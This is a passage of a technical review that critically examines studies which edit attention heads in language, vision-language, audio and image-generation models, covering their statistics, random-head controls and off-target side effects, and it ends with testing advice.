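Llama's gain is smaller than the standard error of a single score, while Gemma's is about 1.7 times that error. This comparison is somewhat too strict, because both versions of each model answered the same problems. The uncertainty in the gain therefore depends on how many outcomes the edit changed. If the edit turned b wrong answers into right ones and c right answers into wrong ones, the gain is b − c, and its standard error is about √(b + c) if the edit makes no difference on average. Llama's gain of 11 would be significant at the usual 5% level only if no more than 31 outcomes changed, for example 21 improvements and 10 losses. Gemma's gain of 31 would be significant with up to about 250 changed outcomes, nearly a fifth of the test. Gemma's improvement could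 therefore be real, while Llama's is probably indistinguishable from chance.

This assumes that the researchers fixed the edit in advance, but they found the factors of 1.4 and 1.2 by grid search and do not say which problems they used. If they used the test set, choosing the best factor would inflate the gain. If an edit had no real benefit but changed 100 outcomes at random, the standard error would be 10 problems, and the best of five independent tries would gain about 12 on average, more than Llama gained. Neighbouring factors change many of the same answers, so the true inflation would be smaller.

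Su and colleagues also used the first 100 questions of the test set to select the heads. This matters less because they didn't use the answers, and 100 questions are under 8% of the set. They could have removed the doubt with almost no extra work by leaving those questions out of the score or by choosing the heads on GSM8K's training questions.

To look for side effects, Su and colleagues tested both models on common sense and programming, and also tested Llama on conversation.

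| Test | Change for Llama-3.1-8B | Change for Gemma-7B |
|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA (common sense) | −0.08 | +0.41 |
| HumanEval+ (programming) | +0.6 | 0.0 |
| MBPP+ (programming) | −1.8 | +1.0 |
| MT-bench (conversation, scored from 1 to 10) | −0.07 | not reported |

The paper concludes that the edit does no notable harm. That is reasonable, but Llama lost 1.8 points on MBPP+ and gained 0.83 on GSM8K. It is hard to treat the gain as an improvement in reasoning while dismissing the larger loss as too small to count as harm.

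### Heads behind confident mistakes

Ren, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are LLMs Confidently Wrong?*, edit heads to change a model's confidence in its answers, using a method called Class-oriented Causal Head Intervention (CoCHI). They test Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B on five sets of multiple-choice questions about general knowledge, science and medicine. They measure confidence as the highest probability the model assigns to any of the four options.

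1. Sort the model's answers into four classes by whether they are right or wrong and whether the confidence is at least 0.5. Take up to ten examples from each class.
2. Run Causal Head Gating on each class, with the model's own answers as the target text, to find the heads that support those answers.
3. Collect the heads that support confident wrong answers and add those that do not support confident right answers.
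4. Rank the collected heads by the higher of their two gate values and set the outputs of the top k to zero.

The researchers chose k, the number of heads to edit, from 1 to 20 by finding the value that gave the lowest calibration error without reducing accuracy by more than 1%. This gave 10 heads for Llama and 8 for the other two models, although they recommend 6 to 8 in the main text. The procedure takes a minute or two and adds no computation when the model runs, since a user can permanently delete the zeroed heads.

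The main measure is expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar confidence, weighted by group size. If a model is 90% confident in 100 answers and gets 60 of them right, that group has a gap of 0.3. Ren and colleagues compare CoCHI with four other methods. The best of the four on Llama is temperature scaling, which divides all of the model's scores by one fitted number. This doesn't change which option scores highest, so accuracy is the same as the unedited model's. The table gives the results for Llama with their spread across runs.

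| Dataset | Accuracy, temperature scaling | Accuracy, CoCHI | ECE, temperature scaling | ECE, CoCHI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 60.1% ± 0.6 | 61.2% ± 6.3 | 0.057 ± 0.004 | 0.049 ± 0.009 |
| MedMCQA | 57.5% ± 3.0 | 57.7% ± 0.8 | 0.056 ± 0.012 | 0.037 ± 0.009 |
| OpenBookQA | 68.3% ± 1.7 | 67.0% ± 0.4 | 0.062 ± 0.011 | 0.052 ± 0.019 |
| MedQA-USMLE | 73.6% ± 0.9 | 73.1% ± 1.9 | 0.120 ± 0.020 | 0.096 ± 0.017 |
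| SciQ | 87.9% ± 2.1 | 90.2% ± 0.2 | 0.035 ± 0.011 | 0.033 ± 0.001 |

CoCHI has the lower error on every dataset, but the ranges overlap each time. Its consistent lead is some evidence of a real effect, but this evidence is weaker because Ren and colleagues chose k to minimise this same error and do not say that they used separate questions to choose it. On Gemma-2-9B, Inference-Time Intervention nearly matches CoCHI on two datasets, with errors of 0.0605 against 0.0601 on MMLU and 0.1725 against 0.1723 on MedQA-USMLE.

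The edit also seems to do less for confident mistakes than the paper's title suggests. Ren and colleagues computed the error separately for confident wrong answers and hesitant right ones. It fell in both groups, but more for the hesitant right answers (by 0.10 on MMLU, for example). In a group of only right answers, the error is the distance between average confidence and 100%, so most of the benefit there comes from the model being surer when it is right. If Ren and colleagues grouped the answers by the unedited model's confidence, they would have picked out unusually high and unusually low values, so some movement towards the middle would be likely under any edit.

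The ranking in the fourth step is another weak point. With the invented values used earlier to explain Causal Head Gating, an irrelevant head would score 0.99, a facilitating head 0.98 and an interfering head 0.03. Among the heads that do not support confident right answers, the method would therefore zero irrelevant heads first and heads that harm those answers last. This may be why the model stays accurate, but an edit meant to remove harmful heads should zero those heads first. Each fit also uses at most ten examples, although Nam and colleagues found that gates can vary considerably between fits.

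The paper's comparison with random heads is difficult to interpret. Zeroing a "size-matched" random set cut Llama's accuracy on MMLU to 21.1%, below the 25% expected from guessing. Zeroing only ten random heads out of 1,024 would be unlikely to do that, since Basile and colleagues inverted random heads in Mistral-7B, which has just as many heads, with little effect on its trivia answers. The random set was probably the same size as the much larger collection from the third step, before the cut to the top ten. Zeroing that collection reduced accuracy to 21.9%, about the same as zeroing the random set. The experiment therefore shows that removing many heads ruins the model's accuracy, but it doesn't show whether the ten heads CoCHI selects improve calibration more than ten random heads would.

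## Results in models that see images or hear sound

A vision-language model usually combines a language model with a vision encoder, a separate network that divides an image into small patches and computes a vector for each. A small network converts these vectors to the width of the residual stream, and the language model processes them as tokens alongside the words of the prompt. Image and text then pass through the same attention heads.

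*Head Pursuit* edits only the language part of the model, not the encoder. To choose heads, Basile and colleagues run SOMP on each head's outputs, averaged over the image tokens. The model never has to predict a word at those positions, so it isn't obvious that the unembedding matrix applies there. For this they rely on earlier work in which the logit lens gave readable words at LLaVA's image tokens.

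### Naming what a picture shows

Basile and colleagues tested LLaVA-NeXT-7B on six image collections. They listed the possible class names in the prompt and told the model to answer with exactly one. For each collection, they inverted the heads whose outputs best matched the class names and counted the answers identical to the correct name. The table shows accuracy relative to the unedited model's, which is set to 1, and the last column gives the median for ten random sets of heads from the same layers.

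| Dataset | 8 heads | 16 heads | 32 heads | 32 random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.69 | 0.28 | 0.12 | 0.99 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.78 | 0.25 | 0.17 | 1.02 |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.88 |
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 0.79 | 0.64 | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| RESISC45 (aerial and satellite scenes) | 0.91 | 0.82 | 0.46 | 0.93 |
| DTD (textures) | 1.01 | 0.94 | 0.58 | 0.96 |

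Inverting 8 heads nearly eliminated correct answers about traffic signs, while inverting 16 barely affected accuracy on textures. Basile and colleagues suggest that this is because more heads perform the same function for textures. Inverting random heads had little effect on most datasets, but inverting 32 of them reduced accuracy on EuroSAT by a quarter, so part of the fall to 0.42 is probably general damage. Heads chosen with the logit lens usually had a smaller effect than those chosen with SOMP. With 32 heads, relative texture accuracy was 1.02 for the logit lens and 0.58 for SOMP, but the two methods were almost equal for handwritten digits.

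The edited model's accuracy on traffic signs is too low to be explained by a loss of recognition alone. GTSRB has 43 classes, so picking class names at random would be right more than 2% of the time, and the edited model was right less often than that. It must have given answers that weren't on the list or consistently picked wrong ones. Exact matching would count "60 km/h" as wrong if the listed name were "speed limit 60". Because the researchers chose heads that write the class names, the edit may have stopped the model from producing the names without affecting what it recognised. Asking the model whether two signs are the same would help to distinguish a loss of recognition from a loss of naming, since the answer would not contain a class name.

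### Heads that several datasets share

Basile and colleagues compared the heads selected for different datasets using Jaccard similarity, which is the number of heads in both sets divided by the number in at least one. Two sets of 16 heads that share 8 have a similarity of 8/24, or 0.33. The two datasets of images taken from above shared many heads, as did the two datasets of digits.

They then inverted the heads selected for one dataset and tested the model on another. Inverting heads from a related dataset reduced accuracy more than inverting heads from an unrelated one. The heads for the digit datasets MNIST and SVHN also reduced accuracy on traffic signs considerably, although road signs look very different from handwritten digits. Many signs show a number, so the researchers suggest that some heads help the model recognise numbers in any kind of image.

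A narrower explanation is that these heads produce numbers in the output. Answers about speed limits contain digits, as do answers about MNIST and SVHN, so inverting heads that produce digits would damage performance on all three. The cross-dataset damage is good evidence that the tasks share heads, but it doesn't show whether those heads help recognize the number in the image or only help produce it in the answer.

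### Captions with fewer or more keywords

Captioning is closer to ordinary use, since the model can describe an image in many ways. Basile and colleagues asked LLaVA-NeXT-7B for one-sentence captions of Flickr30k photographs and counted the words from their lists of colours, sentiments and quantities. They measured caption quality with CIDEr, which counts the short word sequences a caption shares with human captions of the same image. Sequences that are rare in the dataset get more weight, so "dachshund" counts for more than "a dog". Human captions often mention colours, so even an edit that suppressed colour words perfectly would lower CIDEr slightly.

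The table gives keyword counts relative to the unedited model, with relative CIDEr in brackets.

| Concept | Heads | Inverted (α = −1) | Amplified (α = 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colours | 8 | 0.27 (0.96) | 1.53 (0.99) |
| | 16 | 0.18 (0.91) | 1.39 (0.92) |
| | 32 | 0.14 (0.80) | 2.44 (0.89) |
| Sentiments | 8 | 0.10 (0.99) | 4.13 (0.93) |
| | 16 | 0.10 (0.98) | 4.97 (0.90) |
| | 32 | 0.03 (0.97) | 4.57 (0.88) |
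| Quantity | 8 | 0.84 (0.99) | 1.16 (1.00) |
| | 16 | 0.10 (0.83) | 1.50 (0.93) |
| | 32 | 0.09 (0.81) | 1.61 (0.90) |

Inverting 8 heads, or 0.8% of the total, removed 73% of the colour words and 90% of the sentiment words while barely lowering the CIDEr score. It removed only 16% of the quantity words, which fell sharply only when the researchers inverted 16 heads. The claim that 1% of heads is enough therefore holds for two of the three concepts. When the researchers inverted random heads, the median counts were 1.00 to 1.32 times the original. Choosing heads with the logit lens worked much less well. At best, it halved the colour words with 32 heads, and it did not reduce the other two concepts.

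The conference paper states that CIDEr always exceeded 80% of its original value, but its table lists exactly 0.80 for 32 colour heads. Maiorca corrects the wording to "at or above 80%".

The sentiment results are based on very few words. The paper gives only ratios, but every sentiment ratio for the larger LLaVA-NeXT-13B is a multiple of 1/16 after rounding, so the unedited model very probably used only 16 listed sentiment words in the whole test. For LLaVA-NeXT-7B, the ratios for SOMP and the logit lens fit a starting count of 30 in the same way. If so, inverting 8 heads left 3 sentiment words and inverting 32 left 1, a difference too small to be meaningful. The increase under amplification, from 30 words to between 124 and 149, is much too large to be chance.

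Amplifying more heads did not always produce more keywords. Colour words rose less with 16 heads than with 8, and sentiment words peaked at 16, possibly because SOMP ignores sign, so some of the added heads may counteract the rest.

As Basile and colleagues raised α from 2 to 8 for the 32 colour heads, colour words became steadily more frequent and CIDEr gradually fell, by up to 12% for α up to 5. Because these changes were gradual, values near 5 would have given similar results, so choosing 5 probably didn't make the method look much better than it is.

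### Edited captions can be false

A caption stripped of its quantity words can still score well on CIDEr while describing the photograph incorrectly. Basile and colleagues give two examples of edits to quantity, both with 16 heads.

| Unedited | Inverted | Amplified |
|---|---|---|
| Two men holding a large check. | Man holding a check. | Adds that the check is for "ten thousand dollars" |
| Two women walking dogs on leashes. | Woman walking dog on leash. | Three people walking two dogs on leashes. |

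If the unedited captions counted correctly, inversion made both captions false. The model could have dropped the number and kept the plural, as in "Men holding a check", but it described one man instead. English nouns are normally singular or plural, so a caption is hard to write without implying something about quantity. The singular contains no word from the list, so the false caption counts as a success in the keyword count. CIDEr does little to reveal the error because "man", "holding" and "check" still match the human captions.

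Amplification can also introduce errors. In the second example, the model changed the number of people from two to three and specified the number of dogs, which it had not done before. Such additions raise the enhancement score whether or not they are true.

The edits to colour and sentiment have milder side effects in the published examples. Amplifying the colour heads changed "a small dachshund" to "a black and brown dog". The colours may well be accurate, but the caption lost the dog's breed and size. Inverting the sentiment heads changed the caption of another photograph from a young woman with "a smile" to a girl with hair "blowing in the wind". Four photographs are too few to show how often the edits produce errors. Measuring that would require checking each claim in a larger sample of captions against the images.

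### The same tests on three other models

Basile and colleagues repeated the captioning test on LLaVA-NeXT-13B, Gemma3-12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The table gives the share of keywords left after inversion, again with CIDEr in brackets. A dash marks a setting they left out because the captions were too poor, with CIDEr at half its original value or less.

| Concept | Model | 8 heads | 16 heads | 32 heads |
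|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colours | LLaVA-NeXT-13B | 0.23 (0.97) | 0.09 (0.97) | 0.07 (0.93) |
| | Gemma3-12B | 0.33 (0.97) | 0.41 (0.90) | 1.06 (0.68) |
| | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.14 (0.91) | 0.42 (0.82) | 0.44 (0.71) |
| Sentiments | LLaVA-NeXT-13B | 0.25 (1.00) | 0.06 (0.98) | 0.00 (0.98) |
| | Gemma3-12B | 0.36 (1.07) | 0.59 (0.94) | — |
| | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.60 (1.04) | — | — |
| Quantity | LLaVA-NeXT-13B | 0.41 (0.95) | 0.33 (0.93) | 0.04 (0.79) |
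| | Gemma3-12B | 0.79 (0.97) | 0.66 (0.99) | 0.72 (0.92) |
| | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.34 (0.90) | 0.33 (0.87) | — |

The larger LLaVA model behaved much like the smaller one. In Gemma3 and Qwen, editing 8 heads usually suppressed a concept better than editing 32. With 32 heads inverted, Gemma3 used as many colour words as before and wrote considerably worse captions. Inverting 32 random heads also badly damaged its captions. At least 66% of Gemma3's quantity words remained after every edit.

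The advantage of small edits does not extend to amplification in Qwen. Colour words rose to 1.47 times the original count with 8 heads and 2.84 times with 32, without lowering CIDEr. However, amplifying 32 random heads also raised the count to 1.54 times the original, so some of the increase doesn't depend on which heads are amplified.

The effect on image classification varied more between models. Inverting 8 heads almost eliminated correct answers about traffic signs in LLaVA-NeXT-7B. The same edit left accuracy at 0.91 in the 13B version, 0.76 in Qwen and 0.13 in Gemma3. Inverting 32 heads reduced accuracy to 0.06 or less in all three, but inverting 32 random heads also reduced it to about 0.4 in Gemma3 and Qwen.

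### Suppressing one label in an image classifier

Su and colleagues found the "tabby cat" heads in ViT-B/32, a vision transformer that has no language part and assigns each photograph one of ImageNet's 1,000 labels. For each label, they used their cosine ranking to select three heads to edit, about 2% of the model's 144. As they lowered the scaling factor from 1 to −1, average accuracy on the targeted label fell to 0%, while accuracy on the full test set stayed fairly high.

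Zero accuracy is easier to reach here than it sounds, because the edit only has to make some other label score higher than the target. The heads add directly to the target label's score, so inverting them lowers it. A model that labelled every tabby "tiger cat" would have 0% accuracy on tabbies but would still recognise them as cats.

Accuracy over all labels is also a weak test of side effects. If an edit reduced accuracy to zero on ten labels similar to the target, the average over 1,000 labels would fall by only one percentage point. Su and colleagues found that some modules caused more errors than others, and they suspect that similar labels are affected together. Reporting accuracy on the labels most similar to the target would show how narrow the edit is.

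### Strengthening helpful heads and weakening harmful ones

Wang and colleagues edited heads to make vision-language models more accurate instead of changing what they mention. They used the positive and negative heads from their replacement test, which measures how the probability of the correct answer changes without a given head. Let c be the size of a head's effect. They convert it to a number between 0 and 1,

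λ = (c − c_min) / (c_max − c_min)

where c_min and c_max are the smallest and largest effects in the same group. They then multiply a positive head's output by 1 + λ and a negative head's output by 1 − λ. The most helpful head writes twice as much as before, the most harmful one writes nothing, and the weakest head in each group stays the same. The edit never inverts a head.

| Questions about | LLaVA-1.5-7B, before → after | InstructBLIP-7B, before → after |
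|---|---|---|
| Attributes (colour, material) | 77.5% → 82.8% | 79.5% → 84.1% |
| Objects | 93.4% → 95.0% | 93.1% → 95.7% |
| Relations (position, action) | 83.3% → 90.7% | 88.6% → 95.2% |
| Average | 84.7% → 89.5% | 87.0% → 91.7% |

Most of the improvement seems to come from suppressing the harmful heads. In both models, removing the ten most negative heads achieved about four fifths of the gain from rescaling. Amplifying the helpful heads therefore added at most about one point.

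The gains were smaller when the researchers applied the heads and factors chosen on a sample of GQA to POPE, which asks whether particular objects are present in an image. LLaVA's accuracy rose by only 0.8 to 1.8 points on POPE's three subsets, compared with 4.8 points on the GQA questions. Heads and factors chosen on POPE itself did no better, so the smaller gain doesn't mean the original selection was wrong for POPE. This kind of edit may have less to correct there.

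A bias towards answering "yes" could explain part of the improvement. Before the edit, LLaVA correctly answered "yes" for only 76.7% of the objects present in POPE's images. The edit raised this to about 80%. POPE has equal numbers of present and absent objects, so the accuracy for absent objects can be calculated. On the subset about popular objects, the accuracy for absent objects fell from about 95% to 93%. The edited model was therefore more likely to answer "yes", which can raise accuracy without any improvement in vision.

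Other evidence suggests that a bias towards answering "yes" does not fully explain the gains. In the replacement test, the positive heads attended to the objects in question, while many negative heads attended to distracting parts of the background. Wang and colleagues also report gains on COCOQA, where a bias towards "yes" would not help because the questions are open-ended and ask about colours, objects and locations.

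### Changing which part of an image a model describes

To find the heads whose attention *Gaze Heads* redirects, the researchers showed Qwen3-VL-8B strips of six comic panels and asked about each panel in turn. A head's score is the share of attention it sends from the last prompt token to the panel in question, averaged over the six questions and 500 strips:

gaze score = (1/6) Σ_k A_(k,k)

A_(k,k) is the head's attention to panel k when the question is about panel k. A head that attends to the first panel regardless of the question scores much lower than one that attends to the panel the question is about.

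The edit restricts the top 100 heads' image attention to one chosen panel. These heads can still attend to text, and the other heads can still attend to the whole strip. The test used 500 new strips and targeted each panel once. Another language model judged which panel each answer described. The described panel was the target in 83.1% of cases for questions about the strip and 79.4% for descriptions of an unspecified panel, compared with 16.7% by chance.

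Redirecting 5 heads succeeded in 36% of cases, and redirecting 100 of the model's 1,152 heads (8.7%) gave the highest success rate. Redirecting all the heads broke the model's output, and the success rate fell to 0.9%. Controlling where a model looks thus took many more heads than controlling colour words in LLaVA.

Researchers can also change the edit's target while the model is writing. When they switched the target panel every 50 tokens, the order of the descriptions closely followed the schedule (rank correlation 0.87, where 1 is perfect agreement). The model kept numbering the panels "1, 2, 3" while it described them in the order set by the edit. In ordinary photographs, redirecting the heads to an object made the model name that object in 76.5% of cases, compared with 25.9% when other heads were redirected. The success rate was 80.3% for large objects and 61.7% for small ones, which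 cover few image tokens.

Results in other models were mixed.

| Model | Heads redirected | Success, gaze heads | Success, other heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 10 | 68.6% | 1.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 75 | 72.9% | 1.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 100 | 83.1% | 14.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 500 | 70.2% | 12.0% |
| Ovis1.5-8B | 100 | 68.7% | 13.0% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 90 | 66.2% | 0.0% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 140 | 62.7% | 31.0% |
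| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 160 | 39.0% | 13.8% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 100 | 35.3% | 26.7% |
| Bunny-3B | 10 | 8.3% | 0.0% |

The three weakest models keep the vision encoder fixed while the language model learns to use images, which the researchers suggest may explain their results. LLaVA-NeXT is also the family in which edits to colour and sentiment words worked well, so a model can evidently have heads that specialise in certain words without having heads that control which region it describes.

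Some of the control success rates are suspiciously low. If the edited model kept describing panels as usual, a judge who must pick one of six would match the target about a sixth of the time. Rates near 0% suggest that redirecting the other heads made the output incoherent, which the judge counted as a failure. In those models, the comparison shows that redirecting the gaze heads can leave the output coherent, but it is weaker evidence on whether only those heads determine which panel a coherent answer describes.

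Kadir and Sonntag (2026), in *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?*, question whether the choice of heads matters much even in Qwen3-VL-8B. They placed four photographs in a grid and gave the model a question with four lettered answers, one for each photograph. They redirected the heads' attention once towards the photograph with the correct answer and once towards a wrong one, and measured the difference in the probability of the correct letter. None of the twelve sets of 100 heads they tested, including sets chosen by the gaze score, did significantly better than random sets from the same layers. Single random sets scored from −0.34 to 0.84, so comparing against only one, as *Gaze Heads* did, could make almost any selection look good or bad.

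In a second test, Kadir and Sonntag checked whether the model needs the heads by stopping each set from attending to the image at all. Doing this to the gaze-score sets had no clear effect on the model's answers to questions about a photograph. Doing it to heads chosen by how strongly the words of a question such as "Find the truck" attend to the object lowered the probability of the correct answer by about 0.12. These results weaken the claim that the 100 selected heads are special. They don't overturn the 83.1% success rate, because the original experiment used comic strips and free descriptions instead of photographs and lettered answers.

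### Making a model listen

Models that take in images or sound can answer mostly from the text. *Process then Retrieve* (2026) removed the heads that contributed most to a vision-language model's use of images. Accuracy fell to 68% with 20 heads removed. With 50 removed, the captions relied heavily on generic phrases, which can be fluent but have little to do with the picture.

Glazer, Aharon and Fetaya (2026), in *Are Audio-Language Models Listening?*, tried to correct this tendency in two models that answer questions about sound, Qwen2-Audio-7B and R1-AQA. These models receive audio as extra tokens, much as other models receive images. For each of the 1,024 heads, the researchers measured the share of attention that the last prompt token gives to the audio tokens, then correlated it with whether the model answered correctly. They kept the 20 heads with the strongest correlations, positive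 or negative.

They then ran each question twice, once with the recording and once with silence of the same length. In the direct edit, they increased the difference between the selected heads' outputs in the two runs. If a is a head's output with the recording and b its output with silence, the edited output is

a′ = a + β(a − b)

apart from an averaging factor for layers with several selected heads. This amplifies what the recording changes and leaves the rest of the head's output alone. In a second version, they used the heads only to choose layers. They took the difference between the two runs in the residual stream at those layers, averaged it with more weight for layers that contain more selected heads, and added it to the final vector.

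| Edit | Qwen2-Audio-7B | R1-AQA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.20% | 64.50% |
| Random heads | 49.42% | 64.02% |
| Selected heads | 54.30% | 67.80% |
| Best single layer | 53.82% | 65.21% |
| Layers of the selected heads | 57.25% | 69.40% |

Glazer and colleagues used MMAU, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions about speech, music and other sounds. Editing the selected heads raised scores by 5.1 and 3.3 points, but using those heads to choose layers worked better, with gains of 8.1 and 4.9 points. Choosing layers in the same way from 20 random heads raised scores by only 2.2 and 2.0 points, so the selected heads do help locate useful layers.

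The researchers chose β on separate questions, which makes these gains more trustworthy than if they had tuned it on the test itself. The 57.25% figure must be an average over several runs or an error, because a single run on the test's 1,000 questions can only give accuracies in steps of 0.1 points. Both versions of the edit need two passes through the model for every question.

### Heads in image generators

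The idea also works in the opposite direction, from text to images. Stable Diffusion starts from random noise and removes it in steps, guided by a written prompt. Its cross-attention heads let each position in the emerging image attend to the words of the prompt. In *Cross-Attention Head Position Patterns Can Align with Human Visual Concepts*, Park, Ko and colleagues (2025) scored all 128 of these heads in version 1.4 for 34 concepts, including colours, materials, animals and weather.

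In their procedure, each head compares the image being generated with one sample word per concept, such as "white" for colour. The concept whose word would attract the most attention gets a point for that head. After 2,100 images with 50 steps each, the researchers scale each concept's points to add up to 128. The resulting 128 numbers form the concept's head relevance vector, in which a head of average relevance has a value of 1.

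To test the vectors, Park and colleagues multiplied the attention weights for the prompt's words by −2, in one head after another. They did this after the softmax, so the edit reverses and doubles those words' contribution to a head's output, which a change to the raw attention scores could not do. In one example, a copper object lost its copper appearance after they weakened the 11 heads most relevant to materials. When they started with the least relevant heads, the copper remained visible until they had weakened 71.

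The vectors can also correct a misread word. Stable Diffusion may draw lavender plants when the prompt uses "lavender" as a colour. The correction multiplies each head's attention to that word by

2 × (relevance to the intended concept) − (relevance to the unintended concept)

A head with a relevance of 3 for colours and 1 for plants gets a factor of 5, while one with 0.5 for colours and 3 for plants gets −2. The average factor over all heads is 1, so the edit mainly shifts influence from some heads to others. In a human evaluation of ten images for each of ten prompts, the share of images showing the wrong meaning of a word fell from 63.0% to 15.9%. The researchers picked prompts that the model often misreads, so 63% is not its usual error rate. The user also has to specify which word is ambiguous and what it should mean.

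The same vectors improved an existing method for editing images. Human judges preferred its results 2.4 times as often as those of the next-best method for changes of artistic style, and 2.5 times as often for changes of weather. Image generators tend to leave something out when a prompt includes several animals or colours. On these prompts, scores for how well the image matched the prompt rose by 2.3% to 6.3%.

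These edits adjust every cross-attention head by a different amount, so they do not show that a few heads are enough. The weakening tests point to larger sets than the 1% in *Head Pursuit*. Eleven heads are 9% of Stable Diffusion's 128. *Cross-Attention Head Position Patterns Can Align with Human Visual Concepts* gives an example from the larger Stable Diffusion XL in which a sofa disappeared only after the researchers weakened the 211 most relevant of the model's 1,300 cross-attention heads, or 16%.

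## Telling a targeted effect from general damage

A fall in the number of colour words in a model's captions can come from precise suppression or from general damage to the model. Basile and colleagues measured caption quality with CIDEr as well as counting colour words. In Gemma3-12B, inverting 32 random heads cut the colour words to 0.27 of their original number and CIDEr to 0.25 of its original value. Inverting the 32 heads that SOMP ranked highest for colour left the colour words at 1.06 and CIDEr at 0.68. The random heads were therefore far better at suppressing colour if judged by keywords alone, but inverting them also damaged the captions more.

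The table gives all figures relative to the unedited model. For random heads, it gives the median of ten sets, with the range of the middle half in brackets.

| Model | Heads inverted | Colour words, selected | CIDEr, selected | Colour words, random | CIDEr, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-12B | 8 | 0.33 | 0.97 | 1.07 (1.01–1.18) | 0.97 (0.95–1.01) |
| | 16 | 0.41 | 0.90 | 1.10 (1.06–1.11) | 0.94 (0.92–0.95) |
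| | 32 | 1.06 | 0.68 | 0.27 (0.12–0.56) | 0.25 (0.09–0.44) |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 8 | 0.14 | 0.91 | 0.99 (0.95–1.12) | 0.96 (0.94–0.97) |
| | 16 | 0.42 | 0.82 | 0.71 (0.63–1.04) | 0.78 (0.71–0.93) |
| | 32 | 0.44 | 0.71 | 0.51 (0.31–0.78) | 0.38 (0.17–0.62) |

Neither edit of 32 heads worked in Gemma3. Editing the random heads removed colour words by ruining the captions, and editing the selected heads did moderate damage without removing any colour words. In Qwen, the two edits of 32 heads look similar by keyword count (0.44 and 0.51), but editing the random heads did far more damage. The targeted effect is clear with 8 heads in both models and with 16 in Gemma3. In those three cases, editing the selected heads removed more than half of the colour words with little loss of quality, while editing the random heads changed little.

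### Held-out data and random heads

A tester should first divide the prompts into three parts, one for choosing the heads, one for choosing k and α, and one for the final measurement. This rules out heads that fit only the selection prompts and settings that scored best by luck. In *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors*, Torop, Masoomi and Dy (2026) used 52 questions about truthfulness to compute their vectors, 326 to choose the settings and 412 for the final test. If a word list defines the concept, the tester should divide the words too, as Basile and colleagues did in their toxicity experiment.

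To test for general damage, the tester applies the same edit to random unselected heads, with the same number in each layer as the selected set. If this produces the same effect, the effect does not depend on which heads in those layers are edited. The numbers are matched by layer because a change in an early layer passes through more of the network than a change in a late one. Held-out data cannot rule out general damage, because the damage would also affect new prompts.

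A control needs more than one random set of heads, because a single set can make amplifying random heads look either harmless or ruinous. Basile and colleagues amplified ten random sets of 16 heads in Qwen2.5-VL-7B as a control for the quantity edit. The median CIDEr was 0.93, but the middle half of the sets ranged from 0.00 to 1.02. About a quarter of the sets destroyed the captions, while others left them intact.

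To compare a selected set with R random ones, Kadir and Sonntag use a rank-based p-value:

p = (b + 1) / (R + 1)

Here b is the number of random sets that score at least as high as the selected set. With ten draws, p cannot fall below 1/11, or 0.09, even if the selected set beats all of them. Twenty draws allow 0.048, just under the usual 5% threshold. Testing twelve selected sets at once with the standard Holm correction requires the smallest p to be at most 0.05/12, which takes at least 239 draws. The ten draws in *Head Pursuit* are too few for a significant result by rank alone, but they are still convincing where the gap is large, as with the 8 colour heads in Qwen. The paper reports the middle half of the random results but not the extremes, so readers can't check whether any random set did as well as the selected one.

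Even control heads from the same layers as the selected heads can make an unfair comparison. If the selected heads write longer vectors than the controls, inverting them changes the residual stream more, regardless of what the vectors represent. Matching the controls on vector length as well would rule this out. A model with few heads per layer may not have enough controls to match. Gemma-2-2B has 8 heads per layer, so if 5 are selected from one layer, only 3 remain for a control that needs 5.

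### A rival selection rule

Random heads are a weak baseline because most heads matter little for any given task. A tester should also edit heads chosen by a simpler rule, with the same k and the same search over α, to see whether the more elaborate ranking adds anything.

Basile and colleagues compared SOMP with a simpler rule that selects heads by their mean logit. When they amplified the 32 heads with the highest mean logits for quantity words, those words fell to 0.33 of their original number and CIDEr fell to 0.54. Amplifying 32 heads chosen by SOMP raised the count to 1.61 times the original, with CIDEr at 0.90, while amplifying random heads left both at about 0.9. The mean logit had selected heads that strongly affect captions but do not control quantity words in the intended direction. A comparison with random heads alone would have shown that SOMP's choice of heads mattered, but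 not that a simpler way of matching heads to words fails.

### Off-target tasks and output quality

The edited model also needs testing on tasks the edit shouldn't affect. Some should be closely related to the concept and others only distantly, because an edit targeting country names is more likely to damage answers about cities than answers to arithmetic problems. Unchanged scores on these tasks rule out the most obvious side effects, but only if the unedited model does well on them, since a model that scores near chance has little room to get worse.

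Basile and colleagues do not report a simple off-target test that their captioning experiment made possible. They had word lists for colours, sentiments and quantities, but they give only the count for the concept each edit targeted. Counting all three kinds of word after every edit would have required no new captions. If inverting the colour heads also removed quantity words, the edit would be suppressing detail in general.

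Measuring output quality helps avoid counting broken text as a success. The table above reports quality beside the keyword count, which leaves readers to weigh the two. Torop and colleagues instead build quality into the score. They use another language model to rate how strongly each response shows the concept and, separately, to judge whether the text has degraded. They score a degraded response as a complete failure, giving it the highest concept rating if the aim was to suppress the concept and the lowest if the aim was to promote it. Under this rule, the captions ruined by editing random heads in Gemma3 would count as failures.

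### Varying the number of heads and the strength

Results at a single k and α may reflect a lucky choice, so the tester should report results for a range of both. At α = 1, the edited model should reproduce the unedited output exactly, and checking this catches some programming errors. As α moves away from 1, a targeted edit should change how much the concept appears in the output well before quality drops. If both change together from the start, general damage is the more likely explanation.

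A sweep also makes it possible to compare edits that leave captions at similar quality. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, inverting 16 selected heads kept 42% of the colour words, with a CIDEr of 0.82. Inverting 16 random heads kept 71%, with a CIDEr of 0.78. The selected heads therefore removed more colour words for roughly the same loss of quality, although the random results vary widely. In Gemma3, the 32-head edits can't be compared this way because the random edit did much more damage. Weakening the random edit, by setting α to 0 or 0.5 instead of −1, might have brought the two to the same quality.

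### Reading the outputs

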